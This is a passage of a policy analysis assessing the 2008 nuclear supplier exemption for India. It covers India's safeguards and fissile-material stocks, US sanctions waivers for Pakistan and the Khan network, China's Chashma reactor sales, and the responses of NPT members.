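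*US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the American industry was still preparing its comments on the draft rules in late August. The rules were still in draft a month later. A large market may still open, since India wants 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2047 and its reactors in operation or under construction total about 16 gigawatts.

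### India's record on restraint

India has kept to its moratorium on nuclear tests. The deal may have helped, but the moratorium was already ten years old when the suppliers exempted India, so it is weak evidence that the deal changed India's conduct.

The safeguards record is better. India finished opening its eight home-built reactors to inspectors in 2014, as promised. It has not gone beyond the 2006 plan where doing so would have constrained the weapons programme. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists four large Indian reprocessing plants and notes that India decided not to open any of them to the IAEA. The list also shows no sign of the new safeguarded plant that India had to build before it could reprocess American fuel.

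India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods in 2017, and the Australia Group on chemical and biological materials in 2018. It aligned its export control lists with theirs, which is a gain if Indian officials enforce them. Membership also gave India a say in each group's decisions, which are made by consensus.

India's enforcement of its export controls has drawn at least one serious complaint. In October 2024 the United States sanctioned a group of Indian companies that it accused of supplying Russia with dual-use goods during the war in Ukraine. India's foreign ministry replied that the companies had broken no Indian law. Russia is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose rules do not ban sales to it, so the dispute was mostly about policy towards Russia. It does show the limits of what the United States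 gained by bringing India into these groups, because India agreed to control the same goods but kept its own view of who should be able to buy them.

Cserveny, the IAEA official who had defended India's limited Additional Protocol as a first step, would have expected larger steps to follow. India took more steps, but none was as big a concession as opening the eight reactors to inspection.

### How imported fuel could make bombs

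Critics of the deal argued that uranium is interchangeable. Safeguards keep imported uranium out of weapons, but each tonne that India imports for a civilian reactor frees a tonne of its own for use elsewhere. K. Subrahmanyam, a former head of India's National Security Advisory Board, recommended that India classify as many reactors as possible as civilian, run them on imported uranium and "conserve our native uranium fuel for weapons grade plutonium production".

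Four physicists from India and Pakistan worked out how much difference this could make. The calculation by Mian, Nayyar and colleagues (2006), in *Fissile Materials in South Asia*, goes as follows:

1. India's power reactors that ran on domestic uranium had a capacity of 2,990 megawatts. Operating at 80 percent of capacity, they needed about 430 tonnes of uranium a year. The two reactors that made weapons plutonium, CIRUS and Dhruva, needed another 35 tonnes and the enrichment plant 10, for a total of 475.
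2. India milled about 2,000 tonnes of ore a day, 300 days a year. At 0.05 percent uranium, that yielded 300 tonnes a year at most. India was covering the gap of 175 tonnes from old stocks, which would run out by 2007.
3. The eight reactors that India offered for safeguards, plus two older ones in Rajasthan that inspectors already visited, needed about 300 tonnes a year. Under the deal India could import all of it.
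4. The reactors and plants outside safeguards would then need about 375 tonnes. If India opened a planned mine at Nalgonda, its own production would rise to between 450 and 500 tonnes. That would leave a surplus of 75 to 125 tonnes a year after 2014.
5. India could use the surplus to run an unsafeguarded power reactor for weapons. Fuel that stays in a reactor for a long time builds up forms of plutonium that bomb designers don't want, so an operator making weapons material changes the fuel early and uses much more of it. One 220-megawatt reactor run this way could make 150 to 200 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, at a cost of 190 extra tonnes of uranium.

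The surplus would cover between 40 and 65 percent of those 190 tonnes. At the lower output of 150 kilograms, that share comes to roughly 60 to 100 kilograms a year, which is the study's estimate. At 5 kilograms a bomb, this would be enough for 12 to 20 more weapons a year, whereas Dhruva alone made enough for four or five.

The result depends heavily on the new mine. Without it, India would have had 300 tonnes of its own uranium for facilities that needed 375, so imports alone would have produced no surplus. The plan would also have required refuelling machines to work much faster than their designers intended.

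Tellis rejected the whole argument in the Carnegie Endowment's *Atoms for War?* (2006). He said that India did not want the largest arsenal it could build, and that the deal did not affect its capacity to make weapon-grade plutonium. The physicists' figures partly support him. The two weapons reactors and the enrichment plant used 45 of the 300 tonnes of uranium that India mined each year. A government that put weapons first could have kept supplying them, and even expanded production, by letting power stations run short of fuel and giving up electricity. Imports reduced the amount of electricity it would have had to give up, and this seems to be the most defensible version of the critics' claim.

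However, the study also found that India's yearly output of unsafeguarded plutonium from power stations would fall from about 2,000 kilograms in 2007 to 1,250 after 2014, as reactors came under safeguards. This plutonium is reactor-grade, which is harder to use in a bomb but can still be made to explode. Because the timetable was slow, the reactors due for safeguards would produce about four more tonnes of it before inspectors arrived.

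### What India has now

| | 2006 study | Recent estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon-grade plutonium | About 500 kg | 730 kg, give or take 170 (start of 2025) |
| Reactor-grade plutonium outside safeguards | About 11.5 tonnes, in spent fuel | 11 tonnes, give or take 6, already separated (start of 2025) |
| Warheads | 40 to 50 | About 190 (January 2026) |

The recent figures come from the SIPRI yearbook. The stock of weapon-grade plutonium appears to be strong evidence against the critics. Mian and colleagues expected CIRUS to add 45 kilograms before it closed and Dhruva to add 20 to 25 a year. On those assumptions, India would have had 900 to 1,000 kilograms by the start of 2025 without using a power reactor. The current estimate is lower, perhaps because they assumed that the two reactors always ran at full power when they were available. A power reactor making 60 to 100 kilograms a year since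 2014 would have added another 600 to 1,000.

The current estimate of India's weapon-grade plutonium cannot rule out that India secretly ran a power reactor for weapons. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* attributes all of this plutonium to CIRUS and Dhruva. Analysts work out what those two reactors could have made and subtract what India has used, so the total would not include a power reactor's output. Inspectors cannot check the eight reactors in question because India kept them closed to inspection.

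India's warhead count has roughly quadrupled, but it grew by about seven a year both before and after 2012. The rate did not jump once imported fuel arrived and more reactors switched to it. Kristensen and Norris (2012), in *New Nuclear Notebook*, estimated 80 to 100 warheads, and the Federation of American Scientists (2024) estimated 172.

India also did not need much new plutonium for this growth, most of which could have come from assembling warheads with material it made before the exemption. Its 40 or 50 warheads in 2006 would have used less than half of the weapon-grade plutonium it already had. By September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists thought India had enough for 140 to 225 warheads, according to The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026). That range is consistent with about 4 kilograms per warhead. At the 5 kilograms the 2006 study assumed, even the highest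 plutonium estimate would be enough for only 180, fewer than India is thought to have. The warhead count therefore depends a good deal on a guess about bomb design.

Domestic uranium freed by imports could also have gone into submarine fuel, which neither count would include. India has about six tonnes of uranium enriched to around 30 percent, which analysts believe is for naval reactors, and is expanding the plant that enriches it. It commissioned its third submarine armed with nuclear missiles in April 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (2026). The fleet needs far less uranium than the power stations do, so India could probably have fuelled it without imports, but a shortage would have made the decision to do so harder.

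India's 11 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium would be enough for more than a thousand weapons at 8 kilograms each, the study's figure for this kind of plutonium. India says the plutonium is for breeder reactors, so SIPRI lists it as not directly available for weapons. India started loading fuel into its first large breeder in 2024, fourteen years after the planned completion date. The reactor could make more weapon-grade plutonium each year than Dhruva makes in five years. The deal left this risk in place, although the United States had more to offer India then than it has had since. It did not create the risk, because India would have kept both the breeder and the plutonium outside safeguards without the deal.

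Nobody knows what India would have done without the exemption. It might have closed some power stations, opened new mines despite local opposition, or slowed its weapons programme to leave enough uranium for electricity. The imports made a large difference to the arsenal only if India would otherwise have slowed the weapons programme. The published figures make it look unlikely that imported fuel drove a rapid build-up. A second reactor like Dhruva would be the obvious way to turn spare uranium into weapons. India was about to decide on one in 2006, but the panel still describes a new reactor of that size as a reported plan, which also points away from a rapid build-up.

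### Whether the United States got its return

In Tellis's view, the deal was meant to strengthen India as a balance to China, so he would say that an audit of reactors and plutonium misses its purpose. By 2023 he thought the deal had largely worked. The non-proliferation regime had survived, and the United States and India were cooperating on diplomacy, defence and technology to a degree hard to imagine before. Apart from the missing reactor orders, his main complaint was that American officials still refused too many export licences because of India's weapons.

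Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, had argued against this bargain in a 2006 paper for CSIS, a Washington think tank. He wrote that India got "virtually all that they wanted", including freedom to expand its production of bomb material. The United States' gains were mostly "speculative", resting on the hope that partnership would bring benefits later. Those benefits depended on the choices of later governments in both countries, although the exemption itself was certain and hard to reverse.

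Relations since 2025 have tested that hope. In August of that year, twenty years after the joint statement, the Trump administration raised tariffs on most Indian goods to 50 percent. Half of that was a penalty for buying oil from Russia, the country that had won all of India's foreign reactor orders. The administration lowered the tariffs only after a trade deal in February 2026. Einhorn's side of the argument can cite this as evidence that the return from the exception was speculative.

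Much of this is consistent with Tellis's argument. He never expected India to follow American policy, and India can buy Russian oil and still stand up to China on its own border. The quarrel also began with a decision in Washington, so it is weak evidence on whether India was a bad bet in 2005. But the argument becomes hard to test if no amount of friction counts against it. India had its own reasons to resist China long before Bush offered the deal, and some of the cooperation Tellis credits to the deal would probably have come anyway as China grew stronger.

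The SHANTI Act is awkward for both sides. It gave American reactor companies the liability terms they had wanted since 2010, but India passed it four months after the tariffs, when relations with Washington were at their worst in years, so goodwill is unlikely to have been the main reason. India needs a great deal of electricity, and the new terms are also open to French and Russian suppliers.

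## Pakistan: sanctions waived by the United States, reactors sold by China

After Bush and Singh announced their deal in July 2005, Pakistan asked several times for a similar one, and American officials replied that Pakistan was not eligible. But Pakistan did get other exceptions. The United States waived its sanctions laws for most of the 1980s, and again in 2001, because it needed Pakistani help in Afghanistan. China has sold Pakistan power reactors that the suppliers' 1992 rule appears to forbid.

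### Two laws and a centrifuge plant

Congress tied American aid to nuclear conduct in two amendments. The Symington amendment of 1976 stops most aid to a country that trades in uranium enrichment equipment outside international safeguards. The Glenn amendment of 1977 covers reprocessing equipment, and also stops aid to any country that explodes a nuclear device if the NPT does not recognize it as a nuclear-weapon state. A president could waive the Symington amendment by certifying that cutting off aid would seriously harm vital American interests, according to a government summary at the National Security Archive. He also needed reliable assurances that the country would not develop nuclear weapons.

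Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, secretly decided to seek the bomb after India defeated his country in 1971. American intelligence expected him to use plutonium, but A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge plans from an enrichment company in the Netherlands, and in 1978 American officials discovered that Pakistan was building a uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010) reports that the American ambassador showed satellite photographs of the plant to General Zia-ul-Haq, the military ruler who had overthrown Bhutto. Zia called the charge ridiculous and invited American experts to look anywhere they liked. His foreign ministry then refused to let them in, saying that India refused inspections too.

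The United States announced on 6 April 1979 that it had suspended aid to Pakistan. Pakistan's foreign minister, Agha Shahi, had already complained of a double standard, since Washington had never pushed India as hard. In a June memo, Gerard Smith, Carter's envoy on non-proliferation, warned the president that the United States could already be accused of acquiescing in Israel's programme, and that a second exception for Pakistan would leave American non-proliferation policy with little consistency. Carter noted on the memo that he agreed.

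Other officials were already giving up on stopping the programme. A State Department cable that month said the policy had "reached a dead end". It proposed lifting the Symington sanctions as part of a regional bargain in which Pakistan would not test a device. So when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, Washington had an urgent reason to restore aid and little hope that withholding it would work.

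### Aid for the Afghan war

Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, recommended offering Pakistan more guarantees and more arms, and putting security ahead of non-proliferation, according to Foreign Policy's *The F-16 Fiasco* (2011). On 8 January 1980 Carter agreed to ask Congress to exempt Pakistan from the Symington amendment. He wrote in the margin that he would still like some non-proliferation assurance, "not exceeding those we have already gotten", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Carter offered $400 million in aid but refused to sell F-16 fighters. Zia dismissed the aid as "peanuts".

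Ronald Reagan's administration offered much more, a $3.2 billion package starting in 1982. It also sold Pakistan the F-16s and obtained a five-year waiver of the Symington amendment from Congress. A second package, for 1988 to 1993, was worth $4 billion and made Pakistan the third-largest recipient of American aid, after Israel and Egypt, according to MERIP's *Pakistan After Reagan* (1988). Congress added a condition that aid would end if Pakistan tested a nuclear device, but it did not require Pakistan to stop enriching uranium.

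Besides citing the war to justify this, officials hoped that Pakistan would want the bomb less if it had good conventional weapons and a close relationship with Washington. The State Department's own intelligence analysts had warned in March 1981 that "Pakistan will not give up this program", though they thought there was some chance of persuading it not to test. Their warning appears in the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*.

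The first serious test of the policy came in 1982, when American intelligence found Pakistani agents abroad trying to buy metal hemispheres for a nuclear explosive. Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Zia, who denied everything. Walters concluded that Zia was either badly informed or the "most superb and patriotic liar I have ever met". That November, Secretary of State George Shultz reported "overwhelming evidence" that Zia was breaking his assurances. Reagan nonetheless received Zia in Washington the next month and set four limits. Pakistan was not to assemble or test a device, pass on the technology, violate international safeguards, or reprocess fuel without safeguards.

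In September 1984 Reagan added a fifth limit, a ceiling of 5 percent on uranium enrichment, which is enough for reactor fuel but far too low for a bomb. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the government's arms control agency, wanted Reagan to threaten plainly to end aid if Pakistan exceeded the ceiling. Reagan's letter said only that higher enrichment would have "the same implications for our security program" as the other forbidden steps. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr 2015) sets out the argument over the wording. By June 1986 Adelman was reporting that Pakistan had enriched enough uranium to a high enough level for at least one bomb. In August 1987 an American envoy told Zia that enrichment at Kahuta had passed 90 percent. Zia laughed and said Washington would have to take his word that it had not.

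The threat to end aid was not credible, since carrying it out would have hurt the United States' own war effort. The aid laws also gave American officials a reason to avoid getting a straight answer from Zia. If he had admitted what Kahuta was for, the administration could not have told Congress that Pakistan was keeping within the limits. Like Israel, Pakistan protected itself partly by saying nothing in public that would force the United States to make a decision.

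### A certificate that asked for less

Senator John Glenn and others wanted to close this gap in 1985. Under their proposal, aid would continue only if the president certified that Pakistan neither possessed nor was developing a nuclear weapon. The White House could not easily have certified that, and its supporters in Congress passed a weaker version, the Pressler amendment. It required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* argues that the amendment favoured continued aid, though Pakistanis often remember it as a punishment aimed at their country alone. Aid did continue for the first five years, since a country can build almost everything it needs for a bomb before it possesses one.

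Reagan certified Pakistan in 1986. In July 1987 American customs agents arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani national who was trying to buy a special steel for centrifuges and beryllium for weapons. Another law, the Solarz amendment, required the United States to end aid to a government if it or its agents illegally sought American material for a bomb. Adelman urged Reagan to apply it. The State Department argued that this would weaken his position at a critical stage of talks with the Soviet Union over Afghanistan, according to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013). A jury convicted Pervez, Reagan certified Pakistan again, and aid resumed after a pause of about six weeks.

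The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. President George H. W. Bush issued the Pressler certificate for Pakistan once more that autumn, and in March 1990 he waived the Symington amendment for another year (Bush (1990), in *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(d) of the Foreign Assistance Act*). In October 1990 he did not issue the certificate, and most aid stopped. The United States also withheld 28 F-16s that Pakistan had ordered, and still had not delivered them when Pressler (1995) addressed the Senate five years later.

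The end of the war explains the timing better than the progress of Pakistan's programme does. That progress had made the certificate harder to sign by 1990, but the evidence of weapon-grade uranium was already at least three years old, and Washington had disregarded it while the war lasted. Pakistan had used the time to acquire a weapon, and it learned that American tolerance would end regardless of its own conduct.

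The best argument for the policy is that American bargaining discouraged a test, which Rabinowitz and Miller argue about both Pakistan and Israel. Pakistan did wait for years after it could have tested. But it kept waiting for almost eight years after the aid ended, and tested only when India did, so it must have had other reasons as well.

### Sanctions that lasted three years

India tested nuclear devices in May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. President Bill Clinton imposed sanctions on both countries under the Glenn amendment, the first time any president had used it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*, the law left him almost no discretion. It gave him no way to lift the sanctions, so any relief had to come from Congress.

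Congress began easing the sanctions within seven weeks to help American farmers. Pakistan was about to buy 365,000 tonnes of wheat, and the sanctions barred the government credits that financed such sales. Clinton signed an exemption on 14 July, the day before bidding closed. In October Congress let him waive many of the other sanctions for a year, and in 1999 it let him waive all of them indefinitely. He then waived more of the sanctions on India than on Pakistan, where General Pervez Musharraf had just seized power.

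By the summer of 2001 the new Bush administration was hinting that it would lift the remaining sanctions, mainly for India's benefit. After the attacks of 11 September it needed Pakistan again, this time against the Taliban in Afghanistan. On 22 September Bush waived every remaining nuclear sanction on both countries (White House, *Waiver of Nuclear-Related Sanctions on India and Pakistan*, 2001). The waiver set no nuclear conditions for either government. In October Congress also allowed a waiver of the separate ban on aid to governments that had taken power in a coup. *India and Pakistan* (Rennack, 2002) records a $600 million package for Pakistan that autumn and a request for $200 million in economic support for 2003, up from nothing in 2001.

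### What Khan sold

Khan had built a network of companies and agents to buy parts for Kahuta. He later used it to sell enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The sales became public after Libya gave up its weapons programme in December 2003, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan kept Khan under house arrest until 2009 but never let American or IAEA investigators question him, and called the affair a "closed chapter".

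The United States did not reimpose sanctions on Pakistan. In June 2004 Bush designated it a major non-NATO ally, a status that makes it easier to buy American arms. Washington accepted Musharraf's position that the government had not authorised the sales, although Khan had run a state laboratory under military protection. Pressing harder could have endangered Musharraf and deprived the United States of his help against al-Qaeda. Pakistan tightened its export controls afterwards, which was probably more useful than sanctions that the United States would soon have had to waive.

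Neither American tolerance nor American sanctions stopped the network. CIA analysts speculated in 1979 that Pakistan might share nuclear technology with Saudi Arabia, Libya or Iraq, and one of Reagan's limits in 1982 was that Pakistan must not pass the technology on. But much of the selling took place in the 1990s, when Pakistan was under sanctions and had little American aid left to lose.

US tolerance of the programme weakened law enforcement against the people who bought for it. In 1984 customs agents caught Nazir Ahmed Vaid trying to smuggle triggers for nuclear weapons out of Houston, but a plea bargain limited his punishment to deportation. An official at the arms control agency conceded that the State Department might have been reluctant to push harder for fear of upsetting Pakistan. In the 1987 case, Pervez's partner, a key figure in Khan's network, left the country just before the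 arrests. A senior State Department official later told Zia that the department had alerted Pakistan to an urgent issue beforehand. Nobody has established whether those alerts revealed that arrests were coming.

### The reactors China said it had already promised

China helped Pakistan's weapons programme directly, mostly in the 1980s and 1990s, with a warhead design and weapon-grade uranium. It also built a civilian power reactor at Chashma, in Punjab, under a 1991 agreement. When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, it told the other members that an earlier agreement committed it to build a second one. According to people who were present, it also listed the goods it still owed Pakistan and said it did not intend to sell any more reactors. But Hibbs (2011) reports in *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* that at a trade exhibition in Beijing in March 2010, he saw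 two more Chashma reactors displayed among a Chinese company's current projects.

That September, China's foreign ministry confirmed the sale of Chashma 3 and 4, two reactors with a capacity of a little over 300 megawatts each. Pakistan could hardly have bought them without China's loan, which covered about 80 percent of the $1.9 billion cost.

China relied on the exception for deals made before a supplier accepted the guidelines instead of asking the group for a waiver, but it was vague about which deal it meant. A foreign ministry spokesperson cited a 2003 agreement. World Politics Review's *China and Pakistan Renew Atomic Friendship* traces the claim to a 1985 accord, and by 2024 China was telling suppliers that all its supply agreements predated 1992. Even the oldest agreement would not be enough, because the guidelines exempt contracts, and a general promise to cooperate is not a contract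 for a particular reactor. The strongest evidence against China's claim is its own 2004 list, because the other members had accepted Chashma 2 as an old commitment on the understanding that there would be no third reactor.

At the group's meeting in New Zealand in June 2010, the United States and several other governments asked China to explain. Chinese officials replied only that all their exports would follow the guidelines. The group gave no joint response. In March 2011 the IAEA's board approved safeguards for the two reactors without objection, though an American official said building them would be "inconsistent" with China's 2004 commitments. The group's public statement that June did not mention the subject. Even India asked only for "clarity and transparency".

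The United States had reasons not to press China on the sale. It wanted Chinese votes for sanctions on Iran, Chinese pressure on North Korea, and Pakistani help against the Taliban. It also had no good penalty available, because expelling China would have freed the country with the most reactors under construction from the group's rules. Hibbs (2010), in *The Breach*, proposed that the United States demand something in return for acquiescing, such as Pakistani agreement to talks on a ban on producing fissile material or better security at Pakistan's nuclear sites. There is no sign that it got either.

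Sharad Joshi, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, thought in 2011 that China would find it extremely difficult to claim that still more reactors belonged to the old agreement, but China made the claim anyway. By early 2013 it had agreed to sell Pakistan a much larger reactor. The Wall Street Journal's *China and Pakistan's Nuclear Collusion* (2013) called on the Obama administration to insist that China seek a waiver this time, but China did not seek one. Two units of about 1,100 megawatts each began commercial operation near Karachi in 2021 and 2022, and construction of a similar one, Chashma 5, started in December 2024. Pakistan now has five Chinese reactors, built or under construction, beyond the two that the suppliers had accepted.

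In practice, grandfathering has served Pakistan better than the waiver has served India, at least in reactors. Four of Pakistan's five grandfathered reactors are already running, while India has yet to start up a foreign reactor ordered since 2008. Pakistan had a supplier willing to lend the money and bear the risk, and India mostly did not. But Pakistan depends on that one supplier, whereas India can buy fuel and equipment from many countries.

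### Did the India waiver cause the Chinese sales?

Hibbs argued in 2010 that the India deal had "opened the door for China". The sequence of events supports him. Pakistan had been asking for Chashma 3 and 4 since 2004, and according to Joshi it wanted to conclude the deal in 2006. China wanted to wait and see whether India got its exemption. In a leaked American cable from 2006, a Chinese official called reports of a two-reactor sale baseless and promised that China would respect its obligations as a member of the group. China went ahead only after the suppliers had exempted India, and Chinese officials then cited the India deal to justify their own.

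However, Pakistan's request and the preparations for the sale came before Bush's offer to India. China had been building reactors for Pakistan since the early 1990s and wanted to establish itself as an exporter. Even without the waiver, it would have had reasons to strengthen Pakistan against India. The delay may also have had ordinary causes, because Chashma 2 was under construction until 2011 and Pakistan could not pay for new reactors without a large loan.

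The waiver made it harder for other governments to object to China's sales, though it gave China no legal help, since it applied only to India and China never asked for one like it. The United States had just pressed the whole group to suspend the rule for a friend, and China had gone along. An American demand that China enforce the same rule against its own friend would have sounded weak, and the Americans barely made one. Most likely, the waiver brought Chashma 3 and 4 forward and made them diplomatically easier for China, but China would have tried to sell Pakistan more reactors eventually anyway. It is harder to credit the waiver with the Karachi units and Chashma 5, because by then China also had the precedent of its own unpunished sale.

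The reactor sales had little direct military effect, because the reactors are under IAEA safeguards and Pakistan makes its weapons material elsewhere, in the enrichment plant at Kahuta and in plutonium reactors at Khushab. The sales did more to weaken the suppliers' rule, since China had shown that a member could ignore the others' interpretation of it without penalty.

### The blocked talks on fissile material

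Governments have wanted since the 1990s to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons. The forum for these talks is the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. In May 2009 its members, including Pakistan, agreed on a programme of work that provided for the talks. Pakistan then prevented the conference from carrying out the programme and has blocked the negotiations ever since.

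Pakistan's first reason is the India deal. Pakistan argues that the waiver upset the balance in South Asia because imported fuel lets India save its own uranium for bombs. Its second reason is that a ban on future production would leave existing stocks alone and make India's lead permanent. Pakistan wants the treaty to cover those stocks too.

The second reason would apply even without the waiver. In the mid-1990s, when the conference first agreed on terms for the talks, Pakistan was already pressing for them to cover existing stocks. A country with a smaller stock than its rival has an interest in producing more before it accepts a ban. The conference had also failed to hold the negotiations for a decade before the 2008 waiver, apart from a few weeks in 1998, mainly because the big powers disagreed over what else it should discuss. Pakistan accepted the programme of work in May 2009, eight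 months after the suppliers granted the waiver, which suggests that the waiver alone had not made the talks unacceptable.

Still, the waiver was more than an excuse, because it made the future gap with India look larger. Pakistan had to plan for what India could do with spare uranium and eight reactors closed to inspectors. The estimates cited earlier suggest that India did not use them for a rapid build-up, but Pakistani planners could not know that in 2009. Many other governments also sympathised with Pakistan's complaint about the waiver, which made it easier for Pakistan to hold out alone. Pakistan may also have had quiet support. Many suppliers suspected that it came from China, the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states never to have declared a halt in production.

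Pakistan's own production is a similar case. According to Joshi, in 2011 Pakistan had 90 to 100 warheads, one plutonium reactor running at Khushab and two more under construction. It had begun the first of those two several years before Bush's offer to India, so the India deal cannot explain it. Work on the other started in about 2006, and a fourth reactor followed around 2011, after the waiver. Pakistan's explanation is at least possible for these two. But Pakistan also wanted plutonium for smaller warheads, and in 2011 it tested the Nasr, a short-range missile meant to stop an Indian armoured attack. It would have wanted plutonium for those warheads whether or not India could import uranium.

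## What states inside the treaty did afterwards

Much of the damage critics predicted could only have come from states inside the treaty. More than 180 governments had renounced nuclear weapons under it, a promise India, Israel and Pakistan had never made. Many of those governments were still deciding whether to accept the Additional Protocol when Bush made his offer to India. If the exceptions loosened the terms for members, their behavior should have changed after 2008.

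### Before and after 2008

No state has left the treaty since the suppliers exempted India. The treaty had 188 parties in 2005, 189 in 2010 and 191 in 2022, according to *NPT Review Conference 2026* (2026) from IDSA, a research institute in New Delhi. North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal, in January 2003, before Bush's offer. The total of 191 still includes North Korea, because the other members have never ruled on whether its withdrawal was valid.

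The Carnegie Endowment (2005) also described North Korea as the only member to have evaded the treaty's controls and become a nuclear power. By late 2026 no other member had done the same, and there was no public evidence that any had begun a new weapons programme after 2008. Iran and Syria have worried inspectors most since then, but both had started before 2008. Iran's secret enrichment work came to light in 2002, and in 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building.

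Few governments would leave the treaty or start a weapons programme over reactor sales to India. Accepting the Protocol is a smaller decision, so a smaller grievance could affect it. By the IAEA's yearly counts, the number of states with both full-scope safeguards and a Protocol in force rose from 84 at the end of 2008 to 114 at the end of 2012, about as fast as it had grown in the decade before. Growth then slowed. Nuclear Engineering International gave the figure for 2023 as 136, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor counted 137 at the end of 2024, when another 47 states had full-scope safeguards but no Protocol.

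The number of Protocols in force kept growing in the first few years after the waiver, which is when it would most likely have stalled if the waiver had put governments off. Some of that growth came from decisions made before the waiver. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) shows that Andorra signed in 2001 but its Protocol took effect only in 2011, and that Albania signed in 2004 but its Protocol took effect only in 2010. Angola, by contrast, signed its Protocol and brought it into force on the same day in April 2010. Growth slowed later, probably because most willing governments had already joined.

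Decisions about the Additional Protocol by states that have or plan reactors matter more than the total number of states that accepted it. Mexico, which runs two power reactors, brought its Protocol into force in 2011. The United Arab Emirates brought its Protocol into force in 2010, before it started building its first reactor. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt still have no Protocol, but they had not accepted one before the waiver either.

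Members could also have made the Protocol a condition of nuclear supply. In February 2004 Bush proposed that only states that had signed it should be able to import equipment for civil nuclear programmes. Seventeen months later he offered India reactors without requiring even full-scope safeguards. The suppliers never adopted his proposal as a general rule, and their 2011 criteria covered only enrichment and reprocessing exports.

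Many members still want the Protocol to remain optional. The draft final document of the 2022 review conference encouraged states to conclude a Protocol but called doing so "the sovereign decision of any State", according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese website on disarmament. At a preparatory session in Geneva in August 2024, the Non-Aligned states, the largest group in the treaty, warned the IAEA against turning voluntary measures into legal obligations, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 16th meeting* (2024). At the same meeting, Egypt's delegate suggested repeating a line from 2010 saying that the Protocol would become universal only once all nuclear weapons were gone.

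At the same session, Egypt and the Non-Aligned group reaffirmed that suppliers should demand full-scope safeguards from non-nuclear-weapon states, the rule the suppliers had waived for India. They refused to accept the Additional Protocol as a new condition. Many would probably have refused anyway, because the Protocol had been voluntary since 1997, but India's exemption gave them a good argument.

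### What researchers have measured

The waiver's effect on members is hard to test directly because there was only one waiver, it took effect on a single day, and no unaffected group of members was available for comparison. Warburg's case study in the *Nonproliferation Review* draws on the negotiating record, congressional debates and interviews with participants. He describes the deal as a trade-off between broad goals such as non-proliferation and a relationship with one country. His method is better suited to explaining how Washington made its choice than to measuring how the treaty's other members responded.

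In the model in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* (Kaplow 2014), each state keeps its commitments only while it expects a certain share of the others to keep theirs. For example, a hypothetical state that needs 90 percent compliance will comply while it expects 95 percent, but will start to cheat if it learns of more violations than it had expected and lowers its estimate to 85 percent. Kaplow tested the model on data about violations of the non-proliferation regime and found strong support for it.

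Kaplow's result concerns violations by members, and India's exemption was not one. By his logic, cheating by Iran or North Korea should worry other members more than trade with India does. Kaplow also suggests that states may infer from a poor record that an institution cannot restrain anyone. Members could have drawn the same conclusion from the exemption, but data on violations do not show whether they did.

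*Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, examines whether slow disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states makes other states less willing to support non-proliferation. Knopf compared the strength of arguments based on security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology. He concluded that signs of a commitment to disarm would tend to increase support, although many other factors also affect what states decide. He considers fairness the most potent reason to expect such a link, since states without nuclear weapons complain that they are being asked to take on new duties such as the Protocol. This makes it plausible that unequal treatment reduces cooperation, but Knopf wrote about the arsenals of the five and compared arguments rather than measuring an effect.

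*Mixed Success in Promoting a New Safeguards Agreement* (Gibbons 2022) examines how Japan, Indonesia and Egypt decided on the Protocol. Japan and Indonesia had brought it into force by the end of 1999, and Egypt was already refusing it before the suppliers granted India a waiver. None of the three cases can therefore be evidence that the waiver changed a government's mind.

The most direct evidence of harm from the India deal is an anecdote from George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment. His *Global Implications of the U.S.-India Deal* (*Daedalus*, 2010) reports that at least one state hoping to develop an advanced nuclear programme put off adopting the Additional Protocol because its leaders were dismayed that the United States was rewarding a country that had refused to join the treaty. This would be strong evidence if it could be confirmed, but Perkovich relied on a conversation with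 one official in May 2009 and did not name the state, so nobody else can check whether it signed later.

### Brazil and Iran

IAEA officials had feared that Brazil would refuse any protocol stronger than India's. Brazil still has no protocol, but its official reason mostly concerns the five nuclear-weapon states. Its defence strategy of December 2008 ruled out new restrictions beyond the treaty until those states made progress on disarmament. At the 2024 session, Brazil's delegate would accept only wording on the Protocol that all members had already agreed on, and complained that the draft served the priorities of a few states.

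Brazil also has practical reasons to refuse wider inspections. In 2004, before Bush's offer to India, it would not let inspectors see all of its centrifuges at Resende, saying it had to protect commercial secrets. Its navy has worked for decades on a submarine reactor, and wider inspections could expose that work. Brazil belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and joined the consensus that exempted India. The waiver may have made Brazil's refusal easier to defend, but there is no sign that it caused the refusal.

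Iran has complained about both India and Israel. Perkovich reported that some Iranians hoped other countries would eventually accept their enrichment programme because Iran, like India, was an important country. North Korea wanted a promised nuclear power plant to start running before the country finished disarming. When an American objected in July 2008, a North Korean diplomat replied, "You did it for India."

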